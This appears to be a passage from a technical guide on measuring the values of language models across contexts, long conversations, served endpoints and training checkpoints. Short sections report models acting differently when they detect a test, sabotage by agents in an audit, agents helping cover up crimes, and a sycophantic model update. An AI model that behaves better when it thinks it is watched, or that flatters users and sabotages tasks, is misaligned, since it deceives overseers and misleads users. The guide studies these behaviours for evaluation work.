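| Model A | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Model A leads by 0.08 when giving advice and trails by 0.04 when drafting emails, whereas without an interaction it would lead by 0.02 in both settings. A company that wanted an email tool that supports autonomy would therefore pick the wrong model if it looked only at the averages. To separate the interaction from noise, the researcher needs to estimate the noise in each cell, for instance by comparing scores on two random halves of the items.

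### What deployment context changes

Trhlik and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on preferences and values. They gave five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairwise choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a neutral condition with only the question. They named the task in one line before the options, and in another line after them told the model to carry it out and choose. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, and the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders.

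One experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether any two contexts produced different choices. They did in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when about 5% would be expected by chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested incidental changes. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the two context lines and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature.

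The gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries shows the size of the shift more clearly. On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B ranked northern countries on average 2.68 positions higher than southern ones in the neutral condition, but only 0.67 higher in a video script. Rewording the lines never changed this gap by more than about a third of a position. On the factual questions, the model ranked every northern country above every southern one in all five contexts.

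A count of significant results doesn't measure the size of an effect, though. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without reasoning, the count rose from 22 to 41 of 60, but the difference between the neutral and video-script gaps fell from about 2.0 positions to 1.0. Its answers had become more consistent between the two option orders, which made small shifts easier to detect. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33 significant comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B had 15, which suggests an interaction but doesn't show how large it is.

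The other experiment tested values more directly by having models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving money, saving animals or avoiding their own shutdown. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, mainly because outcomes such as nuclear war ranked at the bottom in every context. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the least stable categories included human life and animal welfare. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region. This was true for six of the seven regions when the context was a school essay, for two when it was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

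The median factor of 2.47 for exchange rates between outcomes is harder to interpret, because it is the largest of five estimated rates divided by the smallest, and noise alone would push that ratio above 1. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The rewording and temperature checks covered only the country experiment, so there is no comparable noise estimate for the exchange rates. The exchange-rate results also depend on the answer format. For Qwen3-30B, the median factor was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without.

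The neutral condition was a poor baseline. All five models leaned further towards the Global North in that condition than their average across contexts, and further towards the South than that average in video scripts. An audit using bare questions would therefore overstate the northern lean these models show in other kinds of writing. An empty context is still a useful control, but it is one context among others, so its score is not the model's "real" value.

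The study's exploratory test of emotion and personality, where W averaged 0.66, also estimates the interaction between model and context. Nine models each wrote 500 texts in each of the five contexts. Classifiers scored every text on 11 traits, such as anger and openness, and the researchers subtracted the score of a reference text on the same topic. On average, differences between models accounted for 40% of the variance, context for another 40% and the interaction for 19.8%. The interaction's share ranged from 9% for surprise to 41% for anger.

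These percentages don't measure how large the differences are. The median difference from the reference text was 0.3 percentage points and the largest was 8, so the ranking of models often changed even though their writing barely changed. The calculation also used one average per model and context, so the 19.8% includes any noise left in those averages. A buyer could reasonably ignore a 19.8% interaction share in a trait that barely varies, but should take it seriously if the models' scores were 20 points apart.

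### Scripts, simulated users and branches

A long conversation is harder to hold fixed than a one-line context because the model writes half of it. The simplest solution is a fixed script, in which the researcher writes the user's messages in advance and sends the same ones to every model. However, by the tenth message, the scripted text may not fit what the model has written.

A series of unrelated questions avoids that difficulty. Kim and colleagues used one to see how long an instructed value lasts. In the first turn, they told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B to answer as a person who strongly values benevolence, or as one who strongly rejects it. They then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction, and ran the conversation 50 times in each condition. They shuffled the questions each time so that a run of questions inviting kind answers would not be mistaken for an effect of time.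 In both conditions, the benevolence score drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence.

This experiment measures how long a model follows an instruction, and a model could lose an assigned value while its default values stay the same. A third set of conversations with no instruction would help to interpret the result. If the score without an instruction stayed at +3 on the scale from −10 to +10, a fall from +7 to +3 with the instruction would mean that the model had returned to its usual behaviour, and a fall to 0 would mean that something else had changed too.

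Simulated users make the conversation more natural because a second model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes. The researcher controls the user's goal and opening message but not the later wording, so two conditions can differ in what the user said as well as in the setting under study. Repeating each conversation with several seeds averages out some of that variation. The results also depend on which model plays the user, and a real person may be less consistent or more persuasive than a simulated one.

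Branching gives the most control. The researcher saves one conversation at several points, such as after 0, 10 and 40 messages, and asks each test item in a separate copy, as Kovač and colleagues did with their questionnaire. All the items at each point then follow the same history. Changing a single early message and leaving the rest alone isolates that message's direct effect. However, the saved replies may come from another model, so the tested model continues a conversation it would not have had. Ten conversations, three branch points and 40 items require 1,200 answers per model, before repeats.

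### Measuring the path of a conversation

An average over a whole conversation can hide most of what happened in it. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tracked the balance between two competing values turn by turn. If $A_t$ is the score for one value minus the score for the other at turn $t$, and the conversation has $T$ turns, their three measures are

$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t, \qquad \text{ND} = A_T - A_1, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|A_t - A_{t-1}|.$$

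The temporal effect (TE) is the average balance. Net drift (ND) is the change from the first turn to the last, and total variation (TV) is the typical size of the change from one turn to the next. These three invented conversations have the same TE.

| Balance at turns 1 to 5 | TE | ND | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.72 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
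| 0.4, 1.2, 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.8 |

Net drift misses the constant swings in the last conversation, and the average misses the early collapse in the middle one.

Liscio and colleagues tested three open models with ten scenarios, each with a fixed opening message. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, as in the choice between a stable job and a more independent one, and five set universalism against power. Gemma-4-31B played the user for ten turns. In some conditions it pushed towards one of the two values, and in some the researchers also steered the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one.

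The scores come from a linear probe, a simple model trained to estimate values from the assistant's internal activations after each reply. They are therefore not strictly measures of expressed values, and nobody has checked them against human readings of the conversations. The probe is also noisy. For the value "power", its correlation with continuous labels in the test data was only 0.24 to 0.30, and this noise inflates total variation.

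Steering sometimes faded after a strong first turn. In one condition, a system prompt told the assistant to favour self-direction while the user pushed towards security. Qwen3-14B's balance in favour of self-direction fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed in that range. Llama 3.1 70B's declined more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 3.1 8B's held steady. All three models had a positive average, so the average alone would have made the steering look successful in every case.

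Qwen's balance also fell after the first turn when nobody steered it, so a fading system prompt can't be the whole explanation. The opening message may be partly responsible. In the published example, the user first asks outright whether to take the new job, then explores doubts and asks how to weigh the risks. A direct question may draw out a stronger recommendation. A researcher could test this by branching the conversation and asking the same direct question again after ten turns.

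A steered value did not always last, even when the user supported it. When the system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power, the model shifted towards power for three or four turns, then shifted back and favoured universalism by the seventh. Without steering, all three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the assistant and user pulled in opposite directions, the model's default value prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. A test that pushes in only one direction could therefore make a model look very firm or very pliable, depending on the direction.

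A study that reports total variation should always report coherence with it, because repetitive text can make a model's values seem stable. Contrastive activation addition steers a model by adding to its internal activations a vector that represents the difference between the two values. In four conditions, it gave Llama 3.1 8B a total variation of 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other steering methods. But the model was repeating the same phrases, which produced nearly the same probe score at every turn. A judge rated the text's coherence at 23 to 29 out of 100, compared with about 93 without steering.

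### A simulated society with little drift

Much longer simulations can show far less change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from participants in the World Values Survey. Each had a demographic background, a communication style and a position on the survey's two axes (traditional to secular values, and survival to self-expression). The personas talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, averaging about six conversations each. After every conversation, a summary that included any change of stance went into the persona's memory.

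A judge compared each persona's values in its first two conversations with its values over the whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. However, by the strict criterion, only 44.2%, 44.6% and 32.1% of personas, respectively, had expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations. A persona that never adopted its assigned values can still count as stable, so the low drift rates don't mean that the personas kept the values the researchers gave them.

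The differences between these results and the others probably owe a lot to design.

| Study | Value instruction | Change measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Once, in the first turn | Over 100 turns | Gradual decay towards neutral |
| Liscio and colleagues | None, or steering of the assistant, the user or both | Turn 1 to turn 10 | Often large, mostly early |
| Atif and colleagues | Persona and memory supplied for each conversation | First two conversations to whole history | 1.9% to 6.4% of personas |

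Kim and colleagues never repeated their instruction, while Atif and colleagues gave each persona its background and memory again whenever it met someone new. The baselines differ even more. Conversations in the simulated society averaged nearly ten turns, so a baseline of the first two conversations would have included all of the early collapse that Liscio and colleagues found in Qwen. These two conversations also make up about a third of the whole history for a typical persona, and that overlap makes the two measurements more similar. Comparing the first two conversations with the last two would be a cleaner test. The judge's five-point scale was also coarse. A persona that moved from strongly traditional to leaning traditional would still have met the strict criterion for expressing traditional values.

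Removing the demographic details and keeping only the assigned values raised the strict success rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. That ablation used only 82 personas, chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly, so the different mix of personas may account for some of the improvement. GPT-4o's drift rate of 3.7% represents three personas, too few to show that drift had increased. Studies should check that a persona expresses its assigned values at the outset, and report that result separately from later change.

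### When a prompt looks like a test

All of these experiments assume that a model answers a test as it would answer a user. There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but a model might not use that information when it answers.

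Other studies have found that models' answers do change. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being tested. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports a similar pattern for values, with models avoiding less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealing them in response to indirect prompts. One easy precaution is to ask each item in a fresh conversation. Another is to have the model choose between equally desirable options. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models this way with 30 pairs of personality statements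 and found much less socially desirable responding than with rating scales.

The clearest causal evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers. In a task called Donation Bet, adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced this bias and made almost all the models more likely to mention testing in their reasoning. An evaluation labelled as one would therefore have underestimated the bias. Artificial tests can also overestimate bad behavior. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an audit of Gemini agents in which sabotage fell to almost zero once the environment became more realistic and the prompts gave fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, realism may not explain the whole drop.

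A researcher can check a values test for this effect by varying the wording and the announcement separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) does this by crossing benchmark-style and casual prompts with evaluation and deployment framings. Suppose a model chooses autonomy at the following rates.

| | No mention of a test | Prompt says it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Casual message | 0.55 | 0.63 |
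| Benchmark-style question | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The announcement adds 0.08 to the casual version but 0.02 to the benchmark version, possibly because the benchmark format already signals a test to the model. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) uses a simpler design, giving four models the same moral questions with and without an announcement. If applied only to the benchmark-style items in this example, that design would show a difference of 0.02 and miss the larger effect on the casual version.

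Asking a model whether it is in a test can make it suspect one. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which tests whether AI agents help to cover up crimes, added a request to state whether the scenario was an evaluation or a real deployment. GPT-5.2 answered that it was an evaluation in 7 of 10 runs. In the transcripts, models treated the added request as evidence of a test, so their answers could not establish what they had inferred in the original experiment. The question therefore belongs in a separate copy of the conversation, along with copies of some real conversations for comparison. If the model labels the real conversations as tests just as often, its answers tell us little about how realistic the test is.

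The most realistic prompts come from actual use. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes two ways to build them. A researcher can replay a real agent session and add the test question at the end, or have the model write a new reply partway through a real, de-identified conversation. Prompts built the second way, which is a form of branching, made models suspect a test about as rarely as ordinary traffic did. To test a model's respect for autonomy, a researcher could collect conversations in which users describe a family conflict, cut each one just before the assistant's advice and have the model continue.

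Tests of agents also need a realistic environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tries to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. It uses records of UK AI Security Institute staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. A researcher could do the same with the music student's email by placing a real user's ordinary request in the simulated inbox. If the model treats that request as a test, the inbox needs to be more realistic. If it becomes suspicious only when the parents' message appears, the scenario needs rewriting.

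## Monitoring a model in service

Most of the comparisons described so far take place within a few days, when the served model probably stays the same. But a company that runs an advice service on a hosted model may test the model's values in January and need to know whether the results still hold in June. An unchanged model name doesn't guarantee that they do.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

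A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, including by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later. A user who asked about leaving the family business that weekend may have received different advice than they would have before the update.

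The provider can also change the system prompt or other product settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three such changes in its coding agent. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when the company ran a broader set. These problems concerned the quality of the work rather than values, and they affected only certain products. The API, through which developers send requests directly to the model, worked normally, so a monitor using it would have missed them. The company with the advice service should therefore test its own product, with its own system prompt, as well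 as the bare model.

Lower numerical precision (quantisation) is harder for a customer to detect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's released weights. Eleven produced a different distribution of outputs. Quantisation could explain this, but so could fine-tuning or a watermark.

Routing, software and hardware can alter a model's output even when nobody intends to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025, one of which sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At the initial rate, there was a 55% chance that at least one of 100 independent requests would be misrouted, and one odd answer in 100 would barely change an average.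 Another fault came from a compiler bug that made the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so the change was well above the noise floor. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, so an average over its remaining opinions would have compared about 1,470 questions in March with 333 in June. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's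 answers, but not how often providers update models without notice.

### Fingerprinting an endpoint

A full values test is too expensive to run every hour, but a much cheaper one can detect that something has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system that needs only ordinary access to an endpoint. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, repeating a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The embeddings for all the prompts make up one fingerprint.

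To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. If $X$ and $X'$ are random answers from the first fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random answers from the second, the distance is

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The first term measures how far apart answers from different fingerprints are, and the other two subtract the variation within each. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers whose embeddings are 1 apart, and the probability of the first answer falls from 0.9 under one fingerprint to 0.6 under the other. The distance between the fingerprints is then 2 × 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. If the probability had stayed at 0.9, this distance would be zero, even though individual answers would still vary.

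Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the system runs a permutation test. It pools the answers to each prompt, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the total distance. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. The system then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values, a measure of evidence designed for tests that researchers check repeatedly as data arrive. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

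Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves. The system detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, a version upgrade, different serving software and a reduction from 16-bit to 8-bit precision, each at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system raised one alarm per change, which is encouraging, but a handful of trials is too few to establish how often it would raise a false alarm over a year.

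Commercial providers differed widely. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct from DeepInfra triggered a change event, while those from Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December, the system flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware after a machine failed. During a two-day comparison, each provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any other provider's, so a fingerprint could identify who was serving the model. Anyone comparing the values of two models should therefore record the provider as well as the model name.

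Other methods need far fewer tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs.

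A later method works without them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model can determine which one it returns at temperature 0. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

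A fingerprint alarm is a good reason to run the values test early, but it is not evidence that the model's values have changed. Parasail's new hardware, for example, may not have changed the advice anyone received. The values test also needs its own schedule, because an update could change how a model handles family conflict while barely changing its reply to the prompt "x".

### A monitoring routine

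The routine starts with a fixed set of items that the researcher keeps private, because later models may train on public ones. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could try to recognise monitoring requests and give them consistent answers. The wording, option orders and settings should stay the same throughout, because changing a question, even to improve it, starts a new series.

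The baseline should come from several complete runs over about a week, at different times of day, so that it includes the normal effects of server load. The researcher records the dates, provider, model name, settings and response identifiers, then repeats the test on a schedule. The researcher should compare each new result with the baseline as well as with the previous week's result. A value that fell by 0.01 a week would be down by 0.20 after 20 weeks, even though no weekly comparison would look alarming.

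The researcher also sends the same items to a frozen control, a downloaded open-weight model run with fixed software and settings. If a model scores the answers, it should be a downloaded one too, because a hosted model can change. The researcher stores every raw answer along with its score.

Suppose that at baseline the share of advice that supports autonomy was 0.70 for the service and 0.62 for the control. The table shows three possible results some months later.

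| Service | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.62 | The service changed |
| 0.58 | 0.51 | The judge or the test code changed |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | The judge or the test code changed and hid a rise in the service |

Subtracting the control's change from the service's change gives a rough correction. In the second row, this is −0.12 − (−0.11) = −0.01, so the apparent fall almost disappears. If the control's new answers are identical to its stored ones but the scores differ, the problem is in the judge or the scoring code. If the answers differ, something has changed in how the test sends its prompts or runs the control.

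The subtraction works only if changing the judge shifts both models' scores equally, which may not happen if their writing styles differ. Rescoring the service's own baseline answers avoids this problem. Suppose those answers originally scored 0.70 and score 0.61 with today's judge, while the new answers score 0.58. Of the total fall of 0.12, 0.09 comes from the judge and 0.03 from the service.

A control model doesn't reveal scoring errors caused by a change in the monitored model's output format. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The newer version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the testing site rejected. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. The test code hadn't changed, so a control model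 would have scored the same in both months. The same error can occur in a values test if a model starts to write "I would choose Action 1" where the scoring code accepts only "Action 1". The researcher can catch this by tracking the share of answers the code can't parse and reading the stored text whenever that share changes.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A company that tests ten values every week at the 5% level will get many false alarms even if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is

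$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A monitor that tests ten values every week at the 5% level runs 520 tests a year and can expect 26 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction for the ten values lowers the threshold to 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5% or less. The monitor would still average 2.6 false alarms a year. Correcting for all 520 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0001 and keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% or less. Stricter thresholds also make real changes harder to detect. If the standard error of a change is 0.02, the measured change must be 0.039 to reach the 5% level, 0.056 to reach the weekly threshold and 0.078 to reach the yearly one.

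Confirming each alarm is usually a better compromise. The company can use the threshold of 0.005, rerun the items for any value that crosses it, and accept the change only if the second run is significant at the 5% level in the same direction. If the two runs were independent, the expected number of false alarms would be 520 × 0.005 × 0.025 = 0.065 a year, or about one every 15 years. The actual number will be somewhat higher because both runs are compared with the same baseline, and an unrepresentative baseline makes every later week look different. This is another reason to build the baseline from several runs.

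The second run should follow within hours. In their study of near-ties, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the endpoint's behaviour was steady for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. That rule is sensible for finding permanent replacements, but a similar one could have excluded OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company began to withdraw after three days. A weekly test could also have missed it. Frequent fingerprints can help detect changes between values tests.

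### Values in real conversations

A fixed test covers only the situations its author thought of, so a provider can also study the values its model expresses in actual use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) did this at Anthropic. The researchers sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the response depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each conversation, and the researchers analysed the labels without reading the conversations. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to guide a response, which included working standards, such as clarity, that are not on Schwartz's list.

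This produced 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness was the most common, appearing in 23.4% of the conversations, followed by professionalism and transparency. Many others depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude also tended to echo the user's values. Both expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases when Claude supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them.

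In a validation sample, human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time. This kind of check catches wrong labels better than it catches values the extraction missed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude was labelling conversations with models from its own family and might be predisposed to find helpfulness in them. The data also cover only one week, so they can't show change over time.

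Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, is closer to a stability study. It covers 309,815 conversations, split equally across three models and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 for each combination of model and language. The researchers merged the earlier list into 339 broader values, looked for values that tend to appear together, and summarised the patterns on four axes, such as deference versus caution and warmth versus rigour. They controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

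Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, so the difference would be hard to notice in a single chat. Across languages, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian.

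The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, so a model could change considerably in ways the axes miss. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias in the labelling with 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule it out. People who choose Opus may also differ from other users in ways the controls don't capture. Anthropic suggests running the same analysis before and after a release to flag unexpected shifts, which would be a useful addition to a fixed test.

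Outside researchers can seldom monitor a model in service. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a handful of companies hold most of the usage data and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In its pilot programme, three outside groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data for them.

### When the mix of conversations changes

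Usage data can also suggest a change in values when only the users' requests have changed. Suppose a model expresses respect for autonomy in 20% of coding chats and 60% of advice chats. In January, 80% of its chats are about coding and 20% are requests for advice. By June the mix is 60% and 40%. The overall rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.28 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.36.$$

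The rate has risen from 28% to 36%, although the model behaves exactly as before in both kinds of chat. The remedy is to calculate the rate for each kind separately and combine the results with fixed weights. If $r_k(t)$ is the rate in category $k$ at time $t$ and $w_k$ is that category's share at baseline, the adjusted rate is

$$R(t) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(t).$$

With January's weights, the adjusted rate is 28% in both months. Any other fixed weights would also show no change, though the rate would differ. Equal weights, for example, would give 40% in both months.

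The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the model had become less supportive of autonomy by June, so that its rate in advice chats fell to 50%. The overall rate would still have risen, from 28% to 32%, but the adjusted rate would have fallen to 26%.

Reweighting removes only the differences that the categories capture. If "advice" meant mostly career questions in January and mostly family conflicts in June, the rate within that category could rise even if the model stayed the same. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer conversations, and a small category with a large weight makes the result noisy. The researcher must also keep the same labelling model or relabel the old conversations with the new one.

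Because Claude often echoes its users' values, a new group of users could shift the results even within a narrow category. A provider that has kept the old version of its model can test for this by taking a sample of recent conversations, removing the model's last reply from each, and having both versions write a new one. Both versions then respond to the same users and requests, so any difference beyond the noise floor comes from the model or its setup.

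## Measuring how training changes a model's values

The people who train a model can find out when its values changed and which data or method changed them, while an outsider can usually tell only that a served model has changed. Trainers do this by saving copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and giving each one the same test. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al.) does this with two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its procedure is worth copying, although several of its explanations don't fit its own numbers.

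### From 550 questions to a drift score

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o reworded the prompts as questions, and the researchers grouped them by meaning. They kept 11 topics on which people hold different values, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and drew 50 questions from each.

At every checkpoint, the model writes five answers to each of the 550 questions, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o then assigns each answer a probability for each of three labels: support, neutral and oppose. The researchers average these probabilities over the five answers to each question and then over the topic's 50 questions. The result for a topic is three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.30 for support, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for oppose.

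Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

Two measures summarise the path between checkpoints. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a training phase is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s).$$

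If support rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its drift magnitude is +0.15, and the magnitudes for the other two stances must add up to −0.15. Drift time is the share of training that passes before a stance comes close to its most extreme value:

$$\eta_s = \frac{\text{steps until } v(s) \text{ enters the 95\% interval around its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}.$$

Suppose a run lasts 1,500 steps, and support starts at 0.30, then measures 0.44, 0.46 and 0.45 at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500. If the interval around the peak is 0.46 ± 0.04, support is first within it at step 500, so the drift time is 500/1,500, or about 0.33.

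Drift magnitude, like net drift in a conversation, misses any movement between the start and end points. Drift time can be calculated even when the model's values don't change, because a flat but noisy line still has a highest point. It therefore means little unless the drift magnitude exceeds the noise floor. Drift time also can't be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints.

### What keeps each method near its starting point

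In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the frozen reference model. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

which has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Only the learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of the run limit how far it moves.

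PPO has an explicit anchor. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, the objective in simplified form is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

PPO also indirectly tends to keep the model near its existing values, because it trains on responses the model generates. If the model almost never generates responses that oppose immigration, the reward model has few such responses to reward.

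DPO compares the chosen response $y_w$ with the rejected response $y_l$. Let $u(y)$ be the log probability the model gives to a response $y$ minus the log probability the reference model gives to it. Then $h$ measures how much more the model favours the chosen response than the reference model did:

$$u(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x), \qquad h = u(y_w) - u(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

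Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference model is the anchor because the loss depends only on changes relative to it.

SimPO has no reference model. It scores each response by its average log probability per token, $a(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and demands a margin $\gamma$ between the two responses:

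$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

As in SFT, how close the model stays to its starting point depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

### Fine-tuning sets a stance early

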